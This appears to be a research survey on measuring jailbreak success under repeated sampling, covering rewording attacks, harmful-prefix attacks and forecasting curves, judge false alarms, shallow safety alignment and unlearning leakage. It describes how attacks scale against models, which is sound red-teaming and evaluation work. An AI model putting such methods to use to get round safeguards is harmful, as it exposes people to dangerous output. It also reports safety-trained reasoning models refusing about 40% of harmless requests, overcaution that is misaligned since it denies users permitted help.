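All experiments that count a request as failed if any one of many responses looks harmful face a serious objection. Picking out the worst of 10,000 responses also picks out the judge's worst mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, a run of 10,000 responses has about a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even if the model never does anything harmful. To bring that chance below 1%, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless response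 in a million. Such a low rate is hard to verify, because people would have to read about 30,000 harmless responses without finding a single false alarm just to be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

The results from Angell and colleagues put some limits on this explanation. If their judge had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 responses from every model, each model would have failed on at least about 63% of the requests. Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B failed on far fewer. Even if all of Olmo's failures were spurious, the judge's error rate on its responses would be only about one in 50,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, an error rate of one in 7,400 would be enough to explain all of the 74% of requests on which it failed. In principle, the large gap between Olmo and Llama could therefore come from a judge that errs seven times as often on Llama's responses.

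However, the flagged responses must be concentrated on particular requests. If errors were spread evenly over all requests, at a rate of one in 7,400 responses, only 1.3% of requests would have a flagged response after 100 attempts. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 11%. Real weaknesses in the model would produce this pattern, but so would a judge that tends to misread responses on certain topics.

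*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides direct evidence that this judge, StrongREJECT, makes many mistakes on unusual responses. People read 6,642 responses that the judge had flagged, from several kinds of attack on four open models, and rated many of them harmless. False alarms were especially common for a Best-of-N attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the wording. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before a correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful. This lowers the rate too much when a request has several flagged responses, because the attack succeeds if even one of them is truly harmful. For the same reason, the paper recommends collecting several flagged responses to a request before concluding that an attack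 worked.

The same audit found that four other judges did little better than chance at telling the real cases from the false alarms. They may still be useful in general, because the audit included only responses that one judge had already flagged, which leaves out nearly all the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the flagged responses are the ones that matter when an experiment keeps the worst of thousands of responses.

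Deciding what counts as harmful is a separate problem from outright error. Angell and colleagues print the beginning of a response about forged identity documents that scored 0.75, just enough to count as harmful. It contains general information, a warning that forgery is illegal and then the start of a list of steps "for educational purposes". The model has plainly stopped refusing, but a criminal might learn very little from the response.

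Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a Meta model from 2023. They collected 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. In a separate test with one response per request, none of their three judges had found a success.

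| Judge | Successful requests, one response each | Successful requests, 100 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | not done | about 42% |

The first judge counted a response as a success if it contained none of the listed phrases, so incoherent text passed. The classifier was trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, and it scored only one response per request, which another program had selected. The third judge was a larger Qwen model, which rated how specific and convincing each response was. The informal reading largely matched the Qwen model's judgments on the requests that the model had counted as successes.

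Repeated sampling thus raised the true number of successes from none to perhaps 21 of the 50 requests, and the weakest judge's count was more than twice that. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of responses would produce a 50% success rate for a model that never complied. A person's reading of the responses is the only evidence that the successes weren't such errors, and unfortunately it followed no fixed criteria. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training likely suppresses harmful responses without fully excluding them.

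### Small models without safeguards

None of the models in these experiments had more than 32 billion weights. Angell and colleagues included no reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off in the models that offered it. Results for the five models in the first table differ so much that it would be rash to assume a leading commercial model would behave like any one of them. The table doesn't show what causes these differences, because the models vary in size, training data and safety training all at once.

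Every attempt was also a single request in a new conversation, but people who get a refusal often argue or ask a follow-up question.

The models also ran without the safeguards of a commercial product. Suppose a model complies with a request once in 1,000 attempts, and a separate filter stops 99% of the harmful responses. If the filter's misses are random, someone repeating the request would need 100,000 attempts on average to get a harmful response, instead of 1,000. By then the filter would have blocked about 100 responses, which could alert the provider to the repeated requests.

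## Experiments that reword the request, and how success grows with attempts

People who get a refusal can reword the request or repeat it, and each wording has its own probability of drawing a harmful response. Experiments that reword the request at every attempt have reached much higher success rates than plain repetition. They have also tracked how success grows over many attempts, but researchers disagree about the shape of the resulting curves. The proposed shapes lead to different predictions for the hardest requests, where safety training has come closest to removing the behavior.

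### Ten thousand versions of each request

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, took 159 harmful requests and sent each one to the leading models of the time up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the typing each time. People checked every response that the judge flagged. Within 10,000 attempts, GPT-4o gave a harmful response to 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. Claude's figure was already 41% after 100 attempts, although a single attempt with the original wording succeeded on only 0.6% of requests. These models are now long out of date, but the curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted to the results is still the starting point for later work:

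$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$$

The left side is zero when every request succeeds, and it grows as the success rate falls. The number $a$ sets its overall level, and $b$ sets how fast it shrinks as attempts increase. This is a power law, so making ten times as many attempts always divides the left side by the same factor. The two results for Claude imply a $b$ of about 0.28, which means that ten times as many attempts roughly halve the left side. If the curve continued this way, an attacker would need about three million attempts per request to reach a 95% success rate.

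Hughes and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate at the end of each run. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. For the models with the highest final success rates, the predictions were consistently too low.

On three commercial models, 500 reworded attempts succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests, 3.5 to 22 times the rate from repeating the original wording. Rewording may help because the altered versions are more effective on average than the original, or because an attacker who keeps changing the wording doesn't get stuck with a bad one. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful version again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

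Suppose nine in ten versions of a request never work and the tenth works 20% of the time. The average probability of success is 2% per attempt, so 100 attempts with a new version each time have an 87% chance of at least one success. Someone who picks one version at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 10% chance, which is roughly the chance of picking a version that works. A test that repeats a single wording can badly underestimate what the same number of reworded attempts would achieve.

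### Why a power law appears

If the attacker draws each new wording at random in the same way, a request still has a single per-attempt probability of success $p$, averaged over its possible wordings. The chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this against the data from Hughes and colleagues. Each request followed an exponential curve, but the average over all requests followed a power law for most of the models.

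This happens because some requests are far harder than others. After $N$ attempts, requests whose chance of success per attempt is well above $1/N$ have almost certainly succeeded, and those with a chance well below $1/N$ have almost certainly not. The share of requests still failing is therefore close to the share whose chance is below about $1/N$. If the share of requests with a chance below $x$ is proportional to $x^b$, the share still failing after $N$ attempts is proportional to $N^{-b}$. When the success rate is near 100%, this share is almost equal to $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$, so the result matches the fitted curve. With $b$ at 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would halve the share of requests that still fail.

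Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such a supply of hard requests produces a power law and, under mild conditions, that nothing else can. The exponent thus describes how many very hard requests a test set contains for a particular model and attack. The same pattern appears when language models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems, so it isn't specific to safety.

The theory also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, against which success rose faster than any power law. All 159 requests succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no extremely hard requests remained to slow the increase.

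### Forecasting with a Beta distribution

To turn this explanation into a forecast, researchers need a formula for how $p$ varies from request to request. Feng and colleagues use the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its density is

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad B(\alpha,\beta) = \int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}\,dp$$

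where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. Averaging the failure probability $(1-p)^N$ over all requests gives

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp = \frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta+N-1}\,dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

because the second integral is the same constant with $\beta+N$ in place of $\beta$. The success rate is therefore

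$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

For large $N$, the share of requests still failing is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, so $\alpha$ plays the part of the exponent $b$. A small $\alpha$ means many very hard requests and slow growth. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4 and $\beta$ to 4, so the average per-attempt probability is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, or about 9%. The table compares this case with one where every request has that average probability.

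| Attempts | ASR if every request has the same probability | ASR under the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 96% |

One attempt per request isn't enough to distinguish these two cases. Under the Beta distribution, 30% of requests have a success probability below 1% per attempt, including 12% with a probability below 0.1%. The requests below 0.1% make up most of the 11% that still fail after 1,000 attempts.

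Feng and colleagues tested their method, which they call SABER, on every combination of three attacks, two language models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, then pretended to have only 100 of those attempts and forecast the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. (The introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve individual errors average 1.66.)

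For comparison, they also put each request's observed success rate directly into the independent-attempts formula, and the average error was 12.04 points. This simpler method's forecasts are too low because it counts a request with no success in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed, as if training had removed a behavior that just hasn't been seen yet.

SABER's own errors also tended to be underestimates. Its worst forecast was 82.5%, when the true figure was 88.6%. In a statistical check, the Beta distribution fitted adequately in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, either the evidence against it was borderline or too many requests had success rates near 0% or 100%.

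Each set of fitted parameters applies only to one combination of requests, attack, language model and judge. Against GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, an attack that used a specially trained model succeeded more often on the first attempt than one that made random changes to the typing. The random changes overtook it by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. Ranking the two attacks by ASR@1 would therefore put them in the wrong order for anyone willing to make fifteen attempts.

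### A power law whose exponent drifts

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that success doesn't follow a true power law because the exponent keeps growing with the number of attempts. The argument starts from a formula, borrowed from the physics of particles crossing energy barriers, for the probability that one response to one version of a request is harmful. In simplified notation it is

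$$p = e^{-a - h/T}$$

with a cap at 1. The barrier $a$ belongs to the request and stays the same however someone words it. The barrier $h$ belongs to the particular version, and each new version draws it at random. $T$ is the temperature. Five numbers then describe a language model under a given attack: the average of $a$ across requests, how widely $a$ varies, how much a typical request is affected by rewording, how widely that varies, and how closely the two properties go together.

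Biroli fitted these numbers to five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights. The largest runs covered 400 harmful requests, with 100 versions of each and 300 responses to each version. Biroli made most of the versions by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the request's words inside the model, which requires access to the weights. A smaller run used random changes to the typing instead, and no run used paraphrases. The same formula fitted the smaller run's results, but with different parameter values.

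In this formula, the total difficulty of a request, meaning the logarithm of $1/p$ after averaging over versions, roughly follows a bell curve. A bell curve contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so success speeds up relative to a power law as attempts accumulate. For Qwen2.5-7B, under the stricter of two judges, the exponent measured at each point rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.37 at 300 and 0.65 at 3,000. With a Beta distribution, the exponent would have leveled off. This speedup could also explain why the forecasts by Hughes and by Feng tended to be too low.

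Biroli then used data on the first 100 versions to forecast the share of requests still failing at up to 10,000 versions. Under the stricter judge, the barrier formula was off by a factor of less than 1.1 on average for two Qwen models, while the Beta distribution was off by a factor of about 1.5 for one and 1.7 for the other. This is good evidence for the steepening curve. However, the formula is less practical for forecasting, because its initial fit used all 30,000 responses to each request, three times as many as the 10,000 it was predicting, whereas SABER needed 100.

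Biroli also proves from the formula that, for the same total number of attempts, using a new version each time is at least as likely to succeed as sampling several responses to each version. The first few responses to one version raise the chance of success nearly as much as new versions would, but further responses add less and less because the barrier $h$ is the same for all of them.

Temperature affects only $h$, so the formula predicts a smaller effect than the simple square-root rule in the previous section. If temperature acted on the whole barrier, a version that works once in 1,000 attempts at temperature 1 would work 1% of the time at 1.5. Biroli's formula gives about 0.55% with $a$ at 1.8, the average for Qwen2.5-3B. Biroli measured success at four other temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5, and the formula's error was between an eighth and a quarter of the simpler rule's.

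In one pair of fits, Biroli compares Qwen2.5-7B before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which includes safety training. The comparison is reasonable in that both fits use the same noise level, but the run on the base model was much smaller. For the typical request, the probability of a harmful response per attempt fell from about 49% to 1.2%. The variation between requests also grew much larger. Before training, about 95% of requests had a probability between 26% and 91%, and afterwards the range was from about 0.04% to 40%. Training apparently made harmful responses very rare for some requests, while for others they remained almost as easy to get as before.

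These levels come from the more lenient judge. In an audit of responses from the smaller Qwen model, only 14% of those this judge flagged were actually harmful. Under the stricter judge, the typical probability for the trained 7B model is about 0.2%. The fits can't be used to rank the model families by safety, because Biroli chose a separate noise level for each family so that their success rates would be similar.

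### Does growth eventually become exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a different departure from the power law. Without an attack, or under a weak one, they find that the share of requests still failing falls as a power of $N$. When they added text designed to weaken refusals, the share for some models fell as

$$C N^{-\nu} e^{-\mu N}$$

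where $C$, $\nu$ and $\mu$ are constants. The exponential factor takes over once $N$ is well above $1/\mu$. Halder and colleagues saw this with Llama-3.2-3B but not with a stronger OpenAI model, whose curve remained close to a power law under attack.

Their explanation depends on the safest requests. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, $\mu$ is zero and the power law continues indefinitely. But if even the safest request has a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful response per attempt, $\mu$ is about 0.001. Almost every request then produces a harmful response within a few thousand attempts, and the share for which the attack still fails drops sharply. On this reading, the crossover suggests that a strong attack has given every request at least some minimum probability of harm above zero.

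Biroli attributes the crossover to small test sets. With a finite number of requests, the average is a sum of that many exponential curves. Once the easier requests have succeeded, only the hardest is left, and its curve is exponential. This has to happen eventually in any finite set where every request can succeed. When Biroli computed the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests, the change to exponential came earlier in smaller subsets, as this explanation predicts.

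Errors by the judge can also produce a crossover. For Qwen2.5-3B, the crossover came at around 110 attempts under the lenient judge. Of the responses to the 20 hardest requests, Biroli read 97 that only this judge had flagged, and found two harmful. The judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses to those requests, so with repeated attempts every one of them would soon be counted as a success. Under the stricter judge, the fitted curve puts the crossover at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the range of the data.

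Biroli's explanation is convincing for Biroli's data, but it doesn't rule out a real floor in the experiments by Halder and colleagues, which used a different kind of attack. A larger test set could help show whether the crossover in those experiments comes from the size of the set or from a real floor. If it comes from the size of the set, adding requests should move the crossover to a higher number of attempts. If there is a real floor, the crossover should stay in roughly the same place. A real floor would also mean that safety training had not removed the behavior for any request under that attack.

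### Requests that never succeed

The power law, the Beta distribution and the barrier formula all give every request a probability of success above zero, so each implies that the success rate will approach 100% as the attacker makes more attempts. This would be true whatever the data, so fitting such a curve can't provide evidence for Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that enough attempts might eventually succeed on any request.

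In an appendix, Feng and colleagues describe an alternative in which a fraction $\pi$ of requests can never succeed. Statisticians call this a point mass at zero. The success rate becomes

$$\text{ASR@}N = (1-\pi)\left(1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\right)$$

and levels off at $1-\pi$. The difference can be invisible in an ordinary test. The next table compares the earlier example with one where a tenth of requests never succeed and the rest follow a Beta distribution with $\alpha$ at 0.55 and $\beta$ at 4.9.

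| Attempts | Every request can succeed | A tenth of requests never succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 42% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 90% |

With 159 requests, chance alone shifts a measured success rate by three or four points, so nobody could reliably distinguish these two curves using only the success rates at up to 100 attempts. Those rates would fit both the case where safety training has only made the behavior rarer and the case where it has eliminated the behavior for a tenth of the requests.

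Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested three open models behind an added defense, making 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. On the three models, 33, 78 and 85 of the requests never succeeded. They added a point mass to the Beta distribution to allow for these requests, but the curve still didn't fit. It gave success rates of 55%, 19% and 9% at 100 attempts, when the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. Even its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were lower than the rates measured at 100. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misfit to two groups of requests, one that succeeded on nearly every attempt and another that rarely succeeded. They drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts. Their fitting method was also simpler than Feng and colleagues', which may have contributed to the error.

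Softmax never gives an exact zero, so a point mass at zero can be literally true only if truncation or a filter blocks the response. In practice, it represents requests whose probability of success is so far below the others that no realistic number of attempts would succeed. The request to Phi-4 with an estimated probability of 5 in a trillion would be one of these. Whether training has removed the behavior depends on whether the requests that haven't yet succeeded are the low end of a continuous range, where more attempts keep finding new successes, or a separate group far below it. A hundred attempts per request are far too few to tell.

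Biroli's longer runs, with 10,000 versions of each of 400 requests, come closer to an answer. The number of requests that never succeeded depended heavily on the judge.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-3B: requests with no success | Qwen2.5-7B: requests with no success |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 of 400 | 4 of 400 |
| Strict | 5 of 400 | 25 of 400 |
| Both must agree | 39 of 400 | 43 of 400 |

Under the lenient judge, there is almost no sign of requests that never succeed. If both judges must agree, about a tenth of the requests seem never to succeed, although 10,000 failed attempts can't rule out a small chance of success.

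Wrongly flagging responses as harmful can also make requests seem impossible. Hughes and colleagues stopped working on a request once the judge had flagged a response. If a person then rejected the flag, the request usually counted as a failure, even though later attempts might have succeeded. They say this produced a false plateau in the curves for two models. In Biroli's audit of the smaller Qwen model, 3 of 96 responses that both judges had passed as safe were harmful. At that rate, a request with no flagged response in 10,000 attempts could easily have produced a harmful one.

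## Comparisons of models before and after safety training

Repeated sampling shows how often a trained model still misbehaves, but not what the training changed. A low rate could mean that the model has lost the ability behind the behavior, or that it still has the ability but rarely uses it. To find out which, researchers compare the model's weights, activations and token probabilities before and after training.

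### A wrapper around an intact ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what happens to a model's old abilities during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Safety training is one kind of fine-tuning. Nobody has a full list of what a commercial model can do, so they built small models whose abilities they knew. In one experiment, they taught a model to count how often a given letter, such as *a*, appears in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. In many of the fine-tuning examples, the string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could do the new task by counting the *a*'s as before and adding one.

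In some versions of the experiment, the fine-tuned model could no longer count *a* correctly. But deleting just 5 to 15 neurons (the model's small computing units) restored that skill and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues could also calculate the number of *a*'s from the signals between the model's layers, using a simple linear formula. When they retrained the model to count *a*, it needed between 100 and 3,000 training steps, depending on the version, while a comparison model that had learned to count only *b* needed about 4,500.

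"Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks" concludes that fine-tuning added a "wrapper", a small change that alters how the model uses an old ability but leaves the ability in place. The evidence was strongest when each training step changed the weights only slightly. With larger steps, some of the old information faded from the model's internal signals.

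Jain and colleagues also ran an experiment that was a little closer to safety training than counting letters. They taught small models that wrote simple children's stories to include plot twists, then fine-tuned them not to. The most effective of three methods cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the size of the earlier training steps, compared with 31% for the control.

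The fine-tuned model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as the never-trained baseline, but it relearned the behavior faster than the control. The matching rates are weak evidence. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories, and two twists in 16 stories are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 38%.

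Fast relearning in the experiment shows that someone who can change the weights can bring a behavior back, but it doesn't show how often the model produces that behavior with its weights unchanged. A model could store every step of a dangerous procedure and still describe it only once in a trillion attempts. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can undo safety training, but people who can only send requests to a model can't fine-tune it.

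### What safety training adds

Safety training itself seems to work in a similar way. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods: supervised tuning on refusals; direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses; and a form of unlearning that also directly lowers the probability of the unsafe response. Most of the experiments used small models and an artificial language in which certain combinations of task and subject counted as unsafe.

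All three methods made small changes to the weights. These changes added a signal in directions that the original layer hardly used, which moved unsafe requests into a separate cluster inside the model and left safe requests almost unaffected. When the researchers scaled up the weight change from supervised tuning, the model resisted attacks better and still handled safe requests as before.

Successful attacks produced internal signals much like those of safe requests, so the weight change from safety training barely affected them. The model could still carry out a harmful task if it processed the request as safe. This may be one reason attacks' success varies so much with their wording.

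The same clusters appeared in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but those studies compared pretrained models with chat models, which had also learned to follow instructions. Some of the difference may therefore have nothing to do with safety. Researchers have traced some refusals to small parts of particular models, but *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, argues that this does not mean safety as a whole is just a filter added on top.

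### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the outputs of base models and their safety-trained versions. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model. At each position in an answer, they measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token:

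$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_0$ is the base model. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had started, the trained model continued it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

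They also measured how often Llama 2's chat model went on to give a harmful response when the first tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. Without those tokens, the rate was near zero. The last column of the table shows the results for a copy that they trained further, partly on responses that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal.

| Harmful tokens already in place | Original chat model | After the extra training |
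|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The probability of a harmful response is roughly the probability that the model starts to comply times the probability that it then continues harmfully. Suppose a model starts to comply once in 1,000 attempts. If it then continues harmfully 42.1% of the time, 1,000 attempts have about a 34% chance of producing at least one harmful response. If it continues harmfully only 2.8% of the time, the chance is about 3%. In a shallow model, nearly all the protection comes from the low probability of a compliant opening, so a single compliant token at the start can remove most of it.

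Shallow training can still make harmful responses extremely rare. If a compliant opening occurs once in a billion attempts, whether the model would recover afterwards hardly matters to someone repeating the request. The measurements by position show what follows a compliant opening, not how often one occurs. The weakness of shallow training is that anything that makes the opening more likely, such as a higher temperature, raises the total risk almost in proportion.

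In a test that varied the decoding settings, the extra training cut the attack success rate on the same 330 requests from 54.9% to 11.3%. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to depth, because half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals from the first token, and training on those also makes compliant openings rarer.

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to how models are trained. People who write example responses don't normally begin them with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never trained to recover from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well once given the first words, which leaves little for training to correct in the later tokens.

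### Newer models and models that reason about safety

Qi measured models released in 2023 and 2024, and more recent work suggests that shallowness depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the standard method made a token about 27 times less likely on average, and a staged method made it about 8,000 times less likely. (These are geometric averages, converted from the reported differences in logarithms of 3.3 and 9.0.) Even the standard method had some effect well beyond the opening. However, these figures apply only to the specific responses tested, and a model might express the same content in other words.

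Reasoning models complicate the comparison because training can also change the steps before the answer. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) examined two safety-trained reasoning models, STAR-1 and SafeChain. Their KL divergence from the base model was either low throughout or fell steadily as the reasoning went on. The paper's own method kept it higher. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, also reports high divergence throughout responses to harmful requests and little change on ordinary ones. Both papers take high divergence on harmful requests as a sign of deeper safety, but as Qi and colleagues point out, KL divergence measures only how different two models are. It doesn't show whether the difference makes a response safer, or how often harmful responses occur.

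*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a system in which the model assesses the request before deciding how to respond. The effect of safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded. The paper argues that this removes the single weak point at the start of a response. However, the peak suggests that sampling the wrong token by chance at the decision could still lead to a harmful response.

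Safety training for reasoning models can also look complete on plainly worded requests but fail on others. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small DeepSeek model. Both responded safely every time the harmful request appeared directly in the text. When they had to work out the harmful aim from scattered pieces, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe. Yet training had made the model much more cautious in general, raising the share of harmless requests it refused from 1.6% to about 40%.

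### Base models already refuse

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 directly worded harmful requests, a Llama base model refused 47.5%, and one from Mistral's Ministral family refused 29.5%. The paper suggests that developers may now filter harmful text out of the pretraining data or add examples of safe behavior.

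Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, show that a small change to the opening of a base model's response can strongly affect whether it refuses or complies. They fixed the first few tokens of Olmo-3-7B's responses to 200 unsafe requests and let the model write the rest. The share of harmful responses was 0.2% with one opening and 42.4% with another that differed only in punctuation and spacing. An apologetic opening made the model refuse even harmless requests. The base model had learned both refusing and complying from its training data, and the opening largely determined which it did.

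Safety training can therefore have a large effect by making refusals more likely. If it raised the Llama model's refusal rate from 47.5% to 99.9%, refusals would become about twice as common and all other responses together would become 525 times rarer, the kind of shift described by the reweighting formula in the theory section. For the Qwen model, a test with one response per request could show at most an increase in refusals from 97.5% to 100%, even if training had made compliance thousands of times rarer.

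Training may also change how a model refuses. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found a "refusal direction" in base models, a pattern of internal signals that makes a model refuse when it is added. They also showed that the direction from a trained model makes its base model refuse. But *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that training alters this direction while leaving the model's representations of knowledge in place. Training seems to build on the base model's existing refusals, though not simply by making them stronger.

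### The parallel from reasoning

Researchers have had a similar debate about training models to solve problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for correct answers. They counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeded, much like ASR@N for harmful requests. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

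Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, just as a judge's errors can inflate attack success rates. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in one test set. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. They concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

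Several newer results support this for ordinary training. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from, using eight attempts per problem. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to any test score. Wang and colleagues matched the effect of training by fixing two opening tokens, which raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the trained version. The base and trained models also differed most at the first two tokens, so concentrating changes at the start isn't unique to safety training. However, they found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

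Longer or differently designed training can change a model more. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) first found the familiar pattern: given 64 attempts at each problem, a small base model solved all 29 that training appeared to have made solvable. But when they trained another small model for 2,000 more steps, its accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, not counting improvements in formatting.

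Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their starting model solved none of 100 unfamiliar programming puzzles in 128 attempts at each. They first rewarded partly correct programs and then only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The original 12,800 failures imply an average success rate below about one in 4,000, so training did far more than modestly improve reliability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains over base models at 256 attempts per problem, with help from a teacher on the hardest problems.

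These results weaken the argument that safety training can't remove a behavior because training only adjusts what a base model already does. Reinforcement learning can make an almost absent behavior reliable, and can make an existing behavior hard to find. Yue and colleagues found that models failed every attempt on more problems after training than before, although the training had never penalized correct answers. But as with the missing puzzle answers in the theory section, a few hundred failed attempts don't rule out a success rate high enough to matter to a persistent attacker.

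## Experiments that try to remove a behavior or a piece of knowledge outright

Researchers who try to make a model forget particular data can often compare it with a copy retrained without that data. Those who try to remove a behavior have no such copy for comparison, so they rely on weaker evidence.

### Unlearning and the retrained control

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested whether unlearned models still produce the forgotten material under repeated sampling. They gave each response a score $S$ from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the correct answer, and defined leakage over $k$ attempts as the expected value of the highest score:

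$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\big]$$

If every response is either right or wrong, this measure is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in $k$ attempts, and is the counterpart of ASR@N. The estimates came from 200 responses to each question.

The experiments used three public benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about 200 invented authors, and the task is to remove the model's knowledge of 20 of them. MUSE-News uses questions about BBC articles. WMDP tests knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and the experiments used its multiple-choice questions on biology. TOFU and MUSE come with a control model retrained without the material to be removed.

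Most of the unlearning methods lower the probability of unwanted answers while training the model to keep its other knowledge. GradDiff does this directly. NPO lowers the probability less strongly as an answer becomes rarer than it was in the original model, and BLUR-NPO is a variant that balances forgetting and keeping differently during training. PMC instead trains the model on preferred responses selected from its own outputs. The table shows leakage on TOFU for Llama-3.2-1B at temperature 1 without truncation.

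| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained control | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
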